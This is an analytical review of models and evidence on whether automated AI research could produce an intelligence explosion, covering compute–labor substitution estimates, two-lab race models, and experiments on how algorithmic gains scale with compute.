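The production function describes a single moment, but an explosion builds up over time, and better algorithms might stretch the compute for experiments as well as the compute for researchers. Many models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the pace of discovery depends on research effort and on the stock of existing ideas. Ord gives a version for AI in which labor equals compute times efficiency:

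dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

Here C is the compute that runs AI researchers, δ is their productivity, and β, which equals 1−φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates when λ exceeds β. The model does not include experiments, so it has no ceiling on progress.

The two approaches can be combined by putting the production function inside the Jones equation and multiplying both of the function's inputs by A. If a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, then effort doubles too, whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, even if thinking and compute are strict complements. Davidson makes this argument in words, and if it is right, it weakens the sceptics' case more than any dispute over factory data. The argument assumes that experiments can stay small while the largest models grow,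 and Whitfill and Wu get conflicting regression results depending on whether they assume this.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research effort a lab gets from a slightly better model, which lets them avoid choosing a production function. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. With rough values for the other parameters, they find that progress sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, after a period in which its score rose by about 16 points. That comes to 9 percent a point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains. By this estimate, progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although the feedback is getting stronger. The test applies only to the present.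 If experiments became scarce later, the gain per point would fall, and that could not be predicted from today's data.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The models so far assume that enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can do the work of a brilliant one. Tadepalli's October 2026 model drops this assumption by dividing research into tasks. In it, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip delivers on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labor is spread over more tasks.

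An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. Suppose that a one percent advance in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. The conditions are then λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β, where σ now measures how easily one research task replaces another. Dividing each left side by its right side gives a return that has to exceed 1. Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges span the published evidence and the data are very noisy.

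The model also omits the compute used for experiments, and an efficiency return of 1.07 is so close to 1 that even a small role for experiments could push it below 1. If experiments entered with σ equal to 1 and a weight of 10 percent, the return would fall to 0.96. The 49 percent figure is therefore closer to an estimate for a world in which experiments need no compute.

### When better algorithms need bigger training runs

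Cunningham and colleagues also model an extreme case of algorithms that help only labs with enough chips to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is now the capability of a model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A has caught up with T, capability is stuck at T² until the lab gets more compute.

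A lab with a T of 10 raises its capability from 50 to 100 by improving A from 5 to 10, but gains nothing by improving A from 10 to 1,000. A high σ does not help, because the lab is short of training chips rather than ideas. Even with an A of 1,000, the lab would be no more capable than a rival with the same T and an A of 10. If the lab then doubled its training compute, its capability would rise to 400. On this model, a fixed amount of compute would firmly cap the lead, although a lab with twice its rival's compute could reach four times the capability.

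Past algorithmic progress has favored large scales, which makes this model worth taking seriously, but that pattern might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it arose because labs have been scaling up their compute for years, so they looked for algorithms that work at large scale and had little reason to look for others. A lab that expected its compute to stay fixed could direct its automated researchers toward algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Academic labs with few chips already work on such algorithms to some extent.

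## Race models: from a share of compute to a lead in months

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes some strategists who expect any lead in automated AI research to become permanent. They reason that once AI does all the research, the pace depends only on how good the best AI systems are at it, so whoever automates research first, even by a small margin, stays ahead. The growth models above follow a single lab, so they would need a second one to show how much a lead would grow.

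### Two labs with the same research function

Suppose that two labs share the production function above, with the same γ and ρ, but have different amounts of compute, K₁ and K₂. When ρ is negative and a lab has practically unlimited automated researchers, its research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K. The factor γ^(1/ρ) is the same for both labs, so it cancels when one effort is divided by the other:

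F₁/F₂ → K₁/K₂.

A leader with 15 percent of the world's compute would then get 1.5 times the research effort of a rival with 10 percent, however good the leader's AI researchers are.

The leader can gain a much larger advantage if its rival has not automated. If the two labs have equal compute, and compute and cognitive labor have equal weights, the leader's research effort can rise to a ceiling of 5.7 times the rival's at a ρ of −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. Because the rival is short of cognitive labor, ten times the compute would raise its effort only 2.4-fold at a ρ of −0.4. A rival's compute therefore limits the leader's advantage mainly after the rival has automated too.

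If σ is 1, the ratio of efforts is (K₁/K₂)^γ · (L₁/L₂)^(1−γ), which keeps growing as the leader's advantage in thinking grows. If σ is above 1, thinking has an even larger effect, so the ratio of efforts has no fixed upper limit in either case. The table compares a leader that has 10,000 times the thinking of a human staff with two rivals that have the same compute as the leader.

| σ | Leader's effort relative to a rival that has not automated | Relative to an automated rival with a tenth of the leader's thinking |
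|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2,550 | 9.6 |

Even when σ is below 1, the ratio tends to K₁/K₂ only if the leader has no secret methods that make its experiments cheaper.

### Gan's takeoff model

To turn relative effort into months, a model also has to describe how fast compute grows and how much better models speed up research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does this for a "takeoff period". It starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering, called the Automated Coder, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Capability, C, is an index that runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and it rises at the rate

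dC/dt = p(C) · (xK)^½.

K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and p(C) is the research productivity of a model with capability C. Productivity rises tenfold from start to finish, and compute doubles every six months. A lab at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and finishes in 18 months.

Gan assumes the exponent, the tenfold rise and the growth of compute rather than estimating them. The exponent of one half is the same one used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The 18 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, where AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, offers the number "for the sake of example". The results below therefore show what follows from one scenario.

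The arrival date takes three steps to work out. Dividing the equation by p(C) leaves only research compute on the right-hand side. Every lab therefore has to accumulate the same total of (xK)^½ to finish, however much compute it has. Since compute quadruples every year, its square root doubles every year, and the total that a lab accumulates by month T is proportional to √k · (2^(T/12) − 1), where k is its research compute relative to the full-speed lab's. Setting this equal to the full-speed lab's total at month 18 gives

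2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/√k.

With half the research compute, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.83 × 1.41, or 3.59. Reaching that takes 1.84 annual doublings, or 22.1 months. In Gan's example, a lab halves its research share, but the time depends only on the product xK, so a lab with half as many chips in total would take just as long. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| Research compute relative to the full-speed lab | Months to finish | Capability index at month 18 |
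|---|---|---|
| Five times | 10.3 | finished |
| Equal | 18.0 | 1.00 |
| One half | 22.1 | 0.44 |
| One quarter | 26.6 | 0.26 |
| One tenth | 33.1 | 0.15 |

A tenfold gap in compute thus becomes less than a twofold gap in time. In this model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab with a tenth of the compute works about a third as fast. Compute also doubles every six months, so a lab with half the leader's chips has as many as the leader had six months earlier, and it can never finish more than six months behind if both start together.

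A lab that got five times the compute would finish in about 10 months, nearly eight months before a rival whose compute stayed the same. The lead would be longer if the chips came from rivals. If a lab went from 10 to 50 percent of the world's compute and everyone else lost chips in proportion, each rival would keep five ninths of its compute and need 21.5 months, which would put the leader 11 months ahead. A lab would gain much less by moving its own chips from serving customers to research. Gan finds that a lab that raises the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 95 percent finishes in 14.6 months, 3.4 months sooner.

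### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A four-month gap is large in this model because progress speeds up near the end. The full-speed lab reaches the halfway point of the index after about 15 months and covers the second half in about three. When it finishes, a rival with half the compute is still at 0.44 on the index. At that point, the leader's models make research ten times as productive as the Automated Coder did, while the rival's make it 2.8 times as productive. Because the leader also has more chips, it is advancing about five times as fast as the rival, up from 1.4 times at the start.

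The arrival formula does not include the tenfold rise in productivity. If productivity stayed constant or rose a hundredfold, the half-compute lab would still finish in 22.1 months, as long as the full-speed lab took 18. But the half-compute lab's position at month 18 would be 0.71 with constant productivity and 0.26 with a hundredfold rise. How strongly AI speeds up its own development therefore determines the size of the capability gap in a four-month lead, even when it does not change the number of months.

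A leader's lead in time can shrink while its lead in capability grows. Suppose a rival has the same compute as the leader but reaches the Automated Coder six months later. Its chips have doubled by then, so it needs only 14.4 months to finish and does so 2.4 months after the leader. Its lag has fallen from six months to 2.4, but the capability gap has grown from 0.10 on the index when the rival starts to 0.48 when the leader finishes.

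The model also stops when the leader reaches 1, so it leaves out what the leader does before the rival gets there. If the same equation kept running, the leader's capability would become infinite at about month 19, three months before the half-compute rival reached 1. The infinity is an artifact of the equation, but it means the model puts no limit on how far ahead in capability the leader could be by month 22.

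Gan values a lead only by its length in time. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and their chances of winning depend on their arrival dates. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A lead of 4.1 months raises the chance to only about 40 percent. Gan chose how strongly arrival dates affect these chances so that labs in the model would pick the assumed research share, and did not use market data. This measure may be reasonable for selling AI services, where customers can switch later, but we can learn little from it about a lab that could use a large capability gap against its rivals before they caught up.

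### Changing the exponent and the growth of compute

The exponent of one half is a guess, so the next table varies it. The full-speed lab takes 18 months in every row, and the last column gives the half-compute lab's capability index after those 18 months.

| Exponent | Growth of compute | Months with five times the compute | With half | With a quarter | With a tenth | Half-compute lab's index at month 18 |
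|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | fourfold a year | 13.0 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 0.61 |
| ½ | fourfold a year | 10.3 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | fourfold a year | 7.6 | 23.4 | 29.1 | 36.9 | 0.26 |
| ½ | none | 8.0 | 25.5 | 36.0 | 56.9 | 0.44 |
| 1 | none | 3.6 | 36.0 | 72.0 | 180.0 | 0.26 |

While compute keeps growing fourfold a year, raising the exponent from ¼ to 1 adds less than three months to the half-compute lab's delay, though it has a much larger effect on how far along that lab is when the leader finishes. The delay depends more on the growth of compute than on the exponent. In the last row, research speed is proportional to compute and nobody gets new chips, so the half-compute lab takes twice as long as the leader. A rival in Gan's baseline is thus protected largely because its own stock of chips is expected to keep doubling every six months. If a leader could slow that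 growth, its lead in months would be longer.

### When discoveries leak

The calculations so far assume that each lab makes all its discoveries itself, but labs also learn from one another's publications and hire one another's researchers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) accounts for this by having a follower gain 10.6 percent of its remaining capability gap with the leader each month, on top of the progress from its own research. Gan chose the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

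With a leak of this size, the half-compute lab arrives at about 19.8 months instead of 22.1, and its index at month 18 rises from 0.44 to about 0.65. This cuts the lead in time by more than half and the lead in capability by a little over a third. The leak rate is a rough guide at best, because it is based on a guess about two countries, and labs in the same city may leak faster.

Leaks also make a lag in months a poor guide to how long a leader could stop before being caught. In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower six months behind that has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing needs only 4.4 months.

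A leader might also hide its progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose rivals see their internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. It finds that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before rivals can respond.

Leaks may also speed up the whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures the feedback in AI research with a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases. When this number is above 1, a small gain in research ability grows from one development cycle to the next. Suppose two similar labs each have a number of 0.7 alone, and each passes on 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration by itself, but together they can, because their combined number is 1.1. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute makes progress faster without changing this number. At very high research speeds, the time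 needed to build each new model limits the pace, and extra compute then adds little to the acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's race

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also uses compute shares to estimate a lead in months, for a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. In the scenario, a Chinese national project has 10 percent of the world's compute and the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The paper forecasts that China stays three to six months behind through 2028, partly because it steals American algorithms and models. Without leaks, Gan's arrival formula gives a lead of 2.3 to 4.1 months for the same shares. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, since Gan took the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project.

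The AI Futures Project argues that a Chinese advantage in talent would not make up for the difference in chips. In its model, a workforce of AI researchers that is a thousand times larger, with each researcher as productive as the best human, speeds up progress only 25 times, so having two to four times as many talented people would hardly matter. This is a good argument if both projects have automated their research. If only one has, and it moves 25 times as fast as its rival, it would make more than two years of the rival's progress every month.

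AI Futures Project's more detailed *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows one leading project, without rivals, whose compute grows and whose experiments can become a bottleneck. The results range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results by judgment and estimated a 30 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60 percent chance within three.

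This uncertainty affects the lead in months but not the lead in capability. A rival with half the compute would finish 2.7 months behind if Gan's takeoff period lasted 9 months instead of 18, and 5.4 months behind if it lasted 36 months. In both cases the rival would be at 0.44 on the capability index when the leader finished, the same as in the 18-month case.

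## Statistical estimates of how far thinking can replace compute

Most of the models above either assume a value for σ or use one estimated from factories. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate it from AI developers' own choices. One of their regressions gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that, with equal weights on compute and thinking, a lab with fixed chips could increase its research effort about 35-fold by doing a hundred times as much thinking. The other gave −0.10, effectively zero, which implies that the same increase in thinking would add nothing.

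### Estimating σ from prices

When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-conscious lab buys more chips per researcher. How many more depends on how well chips can replace researchers. If the lab minimizes its costs, the production function implies

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab with a σ of 2 will use a hundred times as much compute per person, while a lab with a σ of zero will not change its mix at all. Whitfill and Wu assume that human staff supplied all the cognitive labor before 2025.

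The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. The reported total is 27 firm-years, though these dates add up to 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business-data company | No split between researchers and other staff |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018) | Other figures come from job postings, salary websites and news reports |
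| Price of compute | Epoch AI's chip rental rates | Guesses about which chips each lab used |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models | Years without a major release repeat the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The regression gives each firm its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity between firms. Its estimate of 2.58 has a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and compute per researcher rose by far more than their relative price fell.

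### Why one added control reverses the answer

The first regression treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. But the largest models grew enormously in those years, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, E = x · K/T. T is training compute, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest one is informative enough, x is 1,000. The change adds one term to the regression:

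ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant.

Suppose, for example, that wages stay level, the price of compute falls to a tenth, a lab's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute each grow 3,800-fold. Compute per researcher has then risen 380-fold in response to a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages, which gives a σ of 2.58.

The same calculation can count experiments instead. Each near-frontier experiment now needs 3,800 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 380 times as much as before. The lab can still run the same number of experiments, but it has ten times the staff, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. The relative price of an experiment has risen 380-fold while experiments per researcher have fallen only tenfold, so σ is 0.39.

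In both calculations, the lab's spending on compute grew 38-fold relative to its spending on wages. If the input is raw compute, the lab spent a growing share of its money on something that was getting cheaper, as firms do when an input substitutes for labor. Near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive, so if they are the input, the growing share fits how firms spend on a complement to labor.

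The second regression's actual estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when data errors are included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With data errors included, the 95 percent ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first regression and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the two regressions disagree.

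But the second estimate has a serious flaw. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Collecting those terms on one side leaves a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. The σ of −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, labs did not employ fewer people when people were relatively expensive. The number of near-frontier experiments (K/T) is fixed at one third for every firm in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

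The same flaw undermines a test they propose. They argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change σ. That would be a good test if they had measured training compute and research compute separately, but their control is research compute multiplied by three. Adding it could therefore change σ even if the raw-compute version were correct.

### How well the estimates hold up

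Whitfill and Wu repeat both regressions with different samples and methods.

| Version | σ for raw compute (standard error) | σ for near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
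| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but two of the raw-compute estimates differ. The estimate from 2020 onward is too uncertain to distinguish σ from 1. In the last row, σ is below 1, but only by about one standard error. The price of compute falls faster in that row because it also reflects better algorithms, whose efficiency is assumed to double every eight months.

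This adjustment looks incomplete because the paper describes changing only the price of compute. If better algorithms make each chip worth more to researchers, they lower the price of effective compute and also raise the amount per researcher. Adjusting both would add the same amount to the growth of ln(K/H) and of ln(w/r), which would move the ratio of the two growth rates toward 1 but could not move it past 1. If the data followed smooth trends, the corrected σ would be about 1.5.

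The fixed ratio of research to training compute is the crudest input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. In the first regression, a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would change only the constant, but a ratio that drifted as chips got cheaper would bias the estimate of σ.

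The wage data have a similar problem. Where they lack company accounts, Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen enormously in value. If total pay grew faster than salaries, the cost of researchers rose more than the data show, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

The method also assumes that labs could hire as many people and rent as many chips as they liked at the going price. A fast-growing lab may have more money than it can spend on good hires, because new staff need managers and training. It would then spend the rest on chips, and in the regression this would look like chips replacing people. Cloud companies that invest in a lab may also supply it with chips on special terms.

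Finally, prices and demand moved together. Labs scaled up partly because larger models worked better and investors gave them more money, so they would have grown somewhat even if chips had not become cheaper. The regressions have no control for trends common to all four firms, so some of this growth can appear as an effect of prices. Whitfill and Wu try to isolate the effect of prices by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect a lab's mix of inputs only through the wages it pays. This helps if a lab's own success pushes up its wages, but it does not remove a trend that local wages share with the growth of AI.

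I put little weight on either number, but compute's share of spending did rise in the data behind the raw-compute result. If σ were 0.7, a thousandfold rise in compute per researcher should instead have cut spending on compute, relative to wages, by more than 90%. Sceptics who think σ is well below 1 therefore need to explain why research requires ever more compute, and the obvious explanation is the need for near-frontier experiments.

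### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Davidson, writing for Forethought, replies that labs may be able to extrapolate from runs that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it has not.

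This is a strong argument against a σ of zero. If σ were zero, research effort would have fallen along with the number of experiments, and progress could have stayed steady only if ideas were getting easier to find (φ above 1). But that is the only condition under which an explosion can happen despite scarce compute, so this explanation would not support the sceptics.

A σ of about 0.7 is harder to rule out. If the number of experiments stayed constant while staff grew, then with equal weights, effort could have risen at most 5.7-fold, however many people the labs hired. If efficiency tripled every year, it rose about 59,000-fold over the decade. For a 5.7-fold rise in effort to produce that gain, r would have to be above 6, while the published estimates that Tadepalli lists have central values of 4 or less. An r that high would mean that ideas were getting harder to find only very slowly,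 and a lab that automated its research could then have a longer burst of progress before fixed compute slowed it down.

Sceptics have two reasonable answers. First, Davidson counts experiments across the whole world, but a single lab can keep its own number constant by increasing its experiment compute in proportion to the size of its training runs. A lab that spends half as much compute on experiments as on its largest run can always run 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size. Second, some of the decade's measured progress may have come from the growth of training runs, since many algorithmic gains are larger at large scales. A lab with fixed compute would miss that part. The history therefore makes a σ near zero hard to believe, but it does not settle whether σ is above or below 1.

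A lab could also avoid the bottleneck for a while by holding the capability of its largest model fixed. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would then let it run ten times as many near-frontier experiments on the same chips. If it used the gain to make its largest model more capable instead, the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. With capability held fixed, its automated researchers would need less compute to run but wouldn't get much smarter, and the lab could put the accumulated gains into one large training run later.

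### Estimates from other industries

The factory estimate that Epoch AI borrowed is uncertain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later version of Oberfield and Raval's work that gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, and notes that this range is for traditional capital rather than AI. The top of the range, 0.7, is barely compatible with Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier result and well below their raw-compute result.

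Factory machines make the product, whereas research compute runs experiments that provide information, and a good researcher can often get the same information from a smaller experiment. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of this, and that optimizing every part of its operations would bring much smaller gains than in AI. This suggests a higher σ in AI research. On the other hand, AI labs might need test equipment that grows thousands of times larger as their products improve, which factories do not. The factory figures are therefore a poor guide to σ in AI research, and could be too low or too high.

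### Better ways to measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues want labs to run randomized trials, which would avoid most of these problems. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomizing compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomized trials to estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by using AI labor instead of human labor. This would also let a lab increase labor a hundredfold or more, the range that matters for an intelligence explosion, which no trial with human staff could cover.

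Their cheapest proposal, a survey of research managers, would need very precise answers. Suppose managers estimate how much faster research would go with twice the compute and the same staff. If compute and staff have equal weights, the correct answer is 1.33 times if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times if σ is 2. Few managers could tell these apart. Questions about a tenfold change would separate the two cases better, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

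Each existing guess also covers a change in only one input, either compute or labor (the thinking), so it cannot separate σ from the weights on the two. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, thought that ten times the compute might make the program five times faster. If speed is proportional to research effort, this implies a σ of about 4.5 if compute and labor have equal weights, 1.15 if compute has two thirds of the weight, and 0.7 if it has four fifths. The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* produced the guesses of 2 to 20 times discussed earlier, but these cover only abundant thinking with limited compute. A useful survey would put both questions to the same people.

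METR (2026) compared the returns to spending on AI agents and on people in optimization problems. Agents did better on small budgets and people on large ones. This shows how well AI labor replaces human labor, but estimating σ would also require varying the compute for experiments.

No one appears to have published a randomized trial or a full survey of managers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 estimates "inconclusive" and still listed surveys and field experiments inside labs as future work.

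## Experiments on how much compute new algorithms need

Experiments can test the need for compute more directly than data on spending can. Researchers can change one algorithm at a time and measure how much compute the change saves, or they can give AI agents a fixed supply of chips and see how much the agents improve a model.

### Retraining models with old and new algorithms

By one estimate, the algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. In tests called ablations, they removed one modern component at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the stripped-down model needed to predict text as well as the full model.

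Most components made less than a twofold difference. The full modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design it replaced, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for innovations the team did not test, such as better training data, brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The Transformer's advantage grew with compute: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, all the innovations together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing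 compute between a larger model and more text contributes 3.7. Together they account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other innovations contribute a combined factor of 2.6.

The extrapolation is long, from about 10^17 to 10^22 arithmetic operations. If the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers know much less about how to scale them. But the two changes that depend on scale accounted for most of the gain in all of these variants, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

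### How a gain can grow with scale

For both designs, prediction error falls as a power of training compute C. Above a floor that no model can get below, the error is a · C^(−α), with an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early Transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the LSTM needs more compute:

saving = k · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ k · C^0.33,

where k is a constant and C is the Transformer's compute. Since 10^0.33 is about 2.1, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles whenever its training compute rises tenfold.

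Suppose a lab invents a method that needs twice as much compute as the old method in a run of 10^20 operations, but whose advantage also doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Operations in the training run | Compute the old method would need for the same result |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | one eighth as much |
| 10^20 | half as much |
| 10^22 | 2 times as much |
| 10^24 | 8 times as much |
| 10^25 | 16 times as much |
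| 10^26 | 32 times as much |

A lab that tried the method only at 10^20 operations would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute could prevent labs from discovering such algorithms as well as using them.

Testing at several small sizes would reduce this risk. In the example, the method's handicap shrinks from eightfold to twofold between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, which a careful researcher would notice. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips, two generations older than the H100, and clearly detected the Transformer's steeper improvement. But the researchers knew which design to test, and the size of the gain at large scale was still very uncertain. A lab could use small runs to find promising methods, but would probably need some large ones to choose between them.

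A lab also needs large training runs to benefit. If the leader can do a run of 10^26 operations and a rival can do one of 10^25, the new method multiplies the leader's effective training compute by 32 and the rival's by only 16. A tenfold gap in physical compute becomes a 20-fold gap, even though both labs know the same method. A leader with fixed compute would get the 32-fold gain once, and would need ten times the compute to double that gain. The min(A, T) · T model described earlier is an extreme version of this dependence on compute.

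Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate how much of the past efficiency gain a lab with fixed compute would have achieved. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 operations, and almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

Progress on today's chips could still be fast. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make whole groups of algorithms useful for the first time. A lab that automated its research at today's scale might find many algorithms that would not have been useful at 10^18 operations. This is speculative, but it is a good reason not to apply the 155-fold figure directly to a lab with more than a million chips.

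### Innovations that took little compute to develop

Many useful algorithms took little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter required almost no training because they do the same calculation faster. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

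Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The Gundlach study seems to conflict with this because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributed. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to develop, and most of its value came later, from larger training runs.

The compute needed for a typical innovation is growing. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, or roughly a month on those chips at 40 percent of peak speed. The hypothetical developer introduced earlier, with 600,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, could run 600 such projects at once. Even if 99 in 100 failed, it would have about six successes a month. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and many of the later large-scale tests,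 so the real compute per success could be much higher, but a leading lab could absorb a large increase.

It is less clear whether innovations that take little compute to develop still help large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale. They tested several in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain of 2 means the model matched the baseline with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needed more compute than the baseline.

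| Innovation | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation share data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (keeps internal values in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
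| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two innovations did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. They may have done even better than the table suggests. Both ended with a lower prediction error than the larger baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The other three rows fit the theory less well. The combined gain of the innovations that were expected to help equally at any scale fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Forethought mentions a similar result for filtering training data, which helps small runs but may be worse than no filtering in very large ones.

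Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. Still, a lab that relied on small experiments might adopt methods whose benefits shrink at larger scale, as well as miss some whose benefits grow.

### AI agents with a fixed compute budget

In 2026, several groups tested how well AI agents use a limited amount of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the programming. A model proposes experiments in words, and a second agent, the same one in every test, runs them using up to 40 hours of chip time on one H100. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human result is the baseline.

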